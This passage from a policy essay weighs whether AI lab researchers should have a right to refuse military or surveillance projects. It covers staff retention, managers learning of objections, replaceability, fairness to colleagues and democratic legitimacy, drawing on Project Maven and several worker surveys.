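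Employers would also benefit from knowing who objects. The engineer who sabotaged the spam tool gave his company a bad product without explaining why. The DeepMind campaigners' proposed "research strikes" would be covert too. According to a Guardian report that Lovely quotes, staff would keep making minor updates to avoid detection. A manager can plan around an open refusal but not one that looks like slow progress. The right would give people who just want to avoid a project a reason to be honest, though it wouldn't end covert resistance by those who want to stop the project altogether.

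### Would it keep cautious people inside?

If the researchers who worry most about misuse resign, those who remain will worry less on average. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried and 15 of them leave. The worried share falls from 30% to about 18%, and fewer people will be willing to object in the next dispute. A right to refuse would let some of those 15 stay at the lab, where they could still review research, question managers and help choose new colleagues.

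Staying does not guarantee influence. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they increasingly worried about what it would do with their inventions, according to a New York Times report quoted by Lovely. Google raised their pay and share awards, and they stayed. Eight years later Google still dropped its weapons pledge. Leaving can give people a stronger voice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the technology's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

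A more awkward problem is that an objector who transfers within the lab leaves the project, which may be where their caution is most useful. One researcher in Widder and colleagues' study worried that a system for identifying faces would enable surveillance. He stayed on the project and persuaded management to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, mainly by arguing that the team was too small for the original plan. If he had moved to another team, the company might have built the system he feared.

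The right would help keep cautious researchers at the company, though some of the projects they refuse would become less cautious. That seems better than losing those researchers altogether, especially at a lab where one shared model serves everyone. But someone who could still change a project from within should consider trying that before refusing.

### Would managers learn anything?

If several researchers refused to work on a project, managers could learn of their objections before anyone resigned or talked to a journalist. One interviewee told Widder and colleagues that leaders sometimes don't know how their staff feel until people "raise a stink", and that work may then pause.

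Lab staff may also not know how many of their colleagues share their concerns. Among the final-year students and recent graduates in Abdalla and colleagues' survey, 30% were concerned or strongly concerned about military use of their labour, but respondents thought only 17% of their field felt that way. If lab staff misjudge each other in the same way, many will assume they are alone and say nothing. A lab could correct this by publishing how many people have refused work on each large project, without naming them.

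Managers can already learn from petitions that people dislike a decision, but a refusal is better evidence that the project has a problem. Signing a petition takes a minute, while declining an assignment concerns a particular task and usually means giving up familiar work for unfamiliar work. A manager who is determined to go ahead can still ignore a refusal as easily as a petition.

Customers may also care whether a lab's staff can refuse work. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026, partly because it had dropped Project Maven after staff protests and they worried it might back out again. A company could conclude that a right to refuse would deter customers. But it could also use the right to reassure them, by showing before it signed a contract that enough staff were willing to do the work.

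### Why can't objectors just quit?

Andrew Duca, founder of a crypto tax software company, told IT Brew that developers should perhaps find a different company if their employer keeps forcing them into such decisions. Critics of refusal in medicine similarly tell doctors to choose another specialty. The advice is reasonable for a famous AI researcher with savings and several job offers.

Quitting is much less reasonable for others. Widder and colleagues' participants mentioned children, medical conditions and debt as reasons they couldn't leave. In the United States, engineers on employer-sponsored visas may have to find another job quickly or leave the country. Duca himself said that developers are more afraid than before of not finding another job. If quitting is the only protection, people without money often can't follow their consciences.

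An objector who leaves also needs somewhere else to work. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted Pentagon terms much like Google's. A pacifist who left Google for any of them could therefore end up with the same customer. Even Anthropic, which refused those terms, has worked with the military, so some objectors would have to leave frontier AI altogether.

Quitting is a fair answer for people who think everything the lab does is wrong, because no transfer would help them.

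### Won't somebody else do the work?

If a researcher refuses to work on a project, a colleague usually does the work instead, and if a whole company withdraws, another often replaces it. After Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir took it over. Palantir's chief executive has said that some of his favourite employees left over a contract with US immigration enforcement, but the contract continued.

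The Department of Defense is unlikely to run out of suppliers. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023) and found that they considered the department an attractive customer but were put off mainly by its contracting rules.

Critics also worry that if conscientious people step aside, people with fewer scruples may take over the work and do it more dangerously. An engineer who turned down a contract told Widder and colleagues that the company had hired someone else. Looking back, he thought it might have been more ethical to take the job and do it badly.

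Lovely replies that workers at rival companies have leverage too, and that one refusal sets an example for the next. This is possible, but Maven is a discouraging precedent. A better reply is that some people are hard to replace. One interviewee, the only competent software developer on a project, thought his resignation had probably ended it. Another heard that a client had cancelled after he left.

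The critics are mostly right about the outcome at a large lab with one or two objectors. But they assume that someone else is available to do the work, so their argument doesn't show that the lab should make a particular person do it. It does give the lab a reason to look more closely at who remains on the project. If half a team declines a targeting project, someone outside the team should check the safety of what the other half builds.

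### Would opt-outs calm the opposition?

Some opponents of military contracts may fear that the right would help management keep those contracts, because it could transfer the people most likely to organise a protest. One engineer who had moved to another project told Widder and colleagues, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it."

Some of the pressure on Google over Project Maven came from employees who resigned. If the company had offered each of them a comfortable transfer, some would probably have accepted, and the staff petition against the project might have had less force.

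On the other hand, people who keep their jobs instead of resigning can keep organising. They can vote in a union ballot and show hesitant colleagues that they can refuse without losing their jobs. No study appears to have compared protests at companies with and without such a right, so either effect could be larger.

The danger is greatest in negotiations, where Google might offer to excuse individuals from project work in exchange for silence about its contracts. The London campaigners could accept a personal right to refuse work without dropping their other demands, but they would have to reject any offer that required their silence.

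### Who carries the load?

When a specialist refuses, colleagues may have to do more work. If only eight of the 12 specialists are willing and the lab doesn't find replacements, the eight have to do the work of 10, or 25% more each. In the pool of 200, nobody has to do extra work.

Some engineers may be glad to take over work that a colleague refuses. In Abdalla and colleagues' survey, for example, some American students said they would be honoured to serve their country through their work.

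The unfairness is worse if unwilling people end up with the work because they are afraid to refuse. A senior researcher can decline and expect a good alternative, while a junior colleague whose visa depends on the job may not want to risk refusing. Written protection would help the junior researcher more than the senior one, who can often arrange a transfer already. The lab should also cover any staff shortage by hiring, postponing the deadline or paying for extra hours. If it adds the work to everyone else's week, colleagues will blame the objector for management's decision.

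### Should engineers decide on defence?

In a democracy, voters choose the government and the government decides how to defend the country. On this view, a few well-paid engineers should not be able to obstruct those decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point about companies during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that he called it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

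AI researchers are also unrepresentative of the public. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to develop AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. The American public's average was 1.56 in an earlier survey with a slightly different question. If researchers' views decided which systems the military got, the outcome could differ considerably from what voters want.

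Democracies have long excused individuals from wars that the government had every right to fight. *Conscientious Objection and Anthropic* (2026) compares the Vietnam-era Seeger and Welsh rulings with the objections of Anthropic's chief executive to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The comparison fits an individual engineer better than a company, because the United States excused Seeger and Welsh from fighting and still fought the war. An engineer's claim is simpler than theirs in one respect, since no law has conscripted her.

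The democratic objection is stronger when only 12 people can do the work, because their refusals could delay a system that an elected government wants. The government could still pay another supplier, train its own specialists or ask legislators for new powers. Under Turner's proposal, the company could retire the contract standards if Congress passed substantial laws on the same uses. An individual right could similarly give way in a real national emergency, but only if the law provided for it, not whenever a customer called its order urgent.

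### What else would people refuse?

The right would also protect people whom the DeepMind campaigners disagree with. One student in Abdalla and colleagues' survey called spying on others "a patriotic duty". An engineer who agreed might refuse to build limits on surveillance into a government's version of a model. Another might refuse to work on a legal advice tool for asylum seekers because he believes it would help people break immigration law.

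Supporters can't avoid this by protecting only refusals they agree with. A lab that excused pacifists but punished the engineer who objected to the asylum tool would be judging whose morality was correct. The lab could still set limits that apply to everybody. It could restrict the right to tasks for a particular customer or use, so that nobody could refuse work on safeguards that protect all users. It could also rule out refusals to work with colleagues or serve people because of their race, sex or religion.

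Safety work for a particular customer is a harder case. Suppose a lab needs 10 people to test whether an army's version of a model misidentifies civilians, and only 12 are able to. Some may refuse because the test would allow the sale to go ahead. If each had a 31% chance of refusing, the lab would have only a 23% chance of staffing the test, by the same arithmetic that gives objectors leverage over a weapons project. If the lab then delivered the model untested, the refusals would have made the army's system more dangerous. A lab that grants the right should therefore train more safety testers than it expects to need, and hold back the model until enough of them have agreed to test it.
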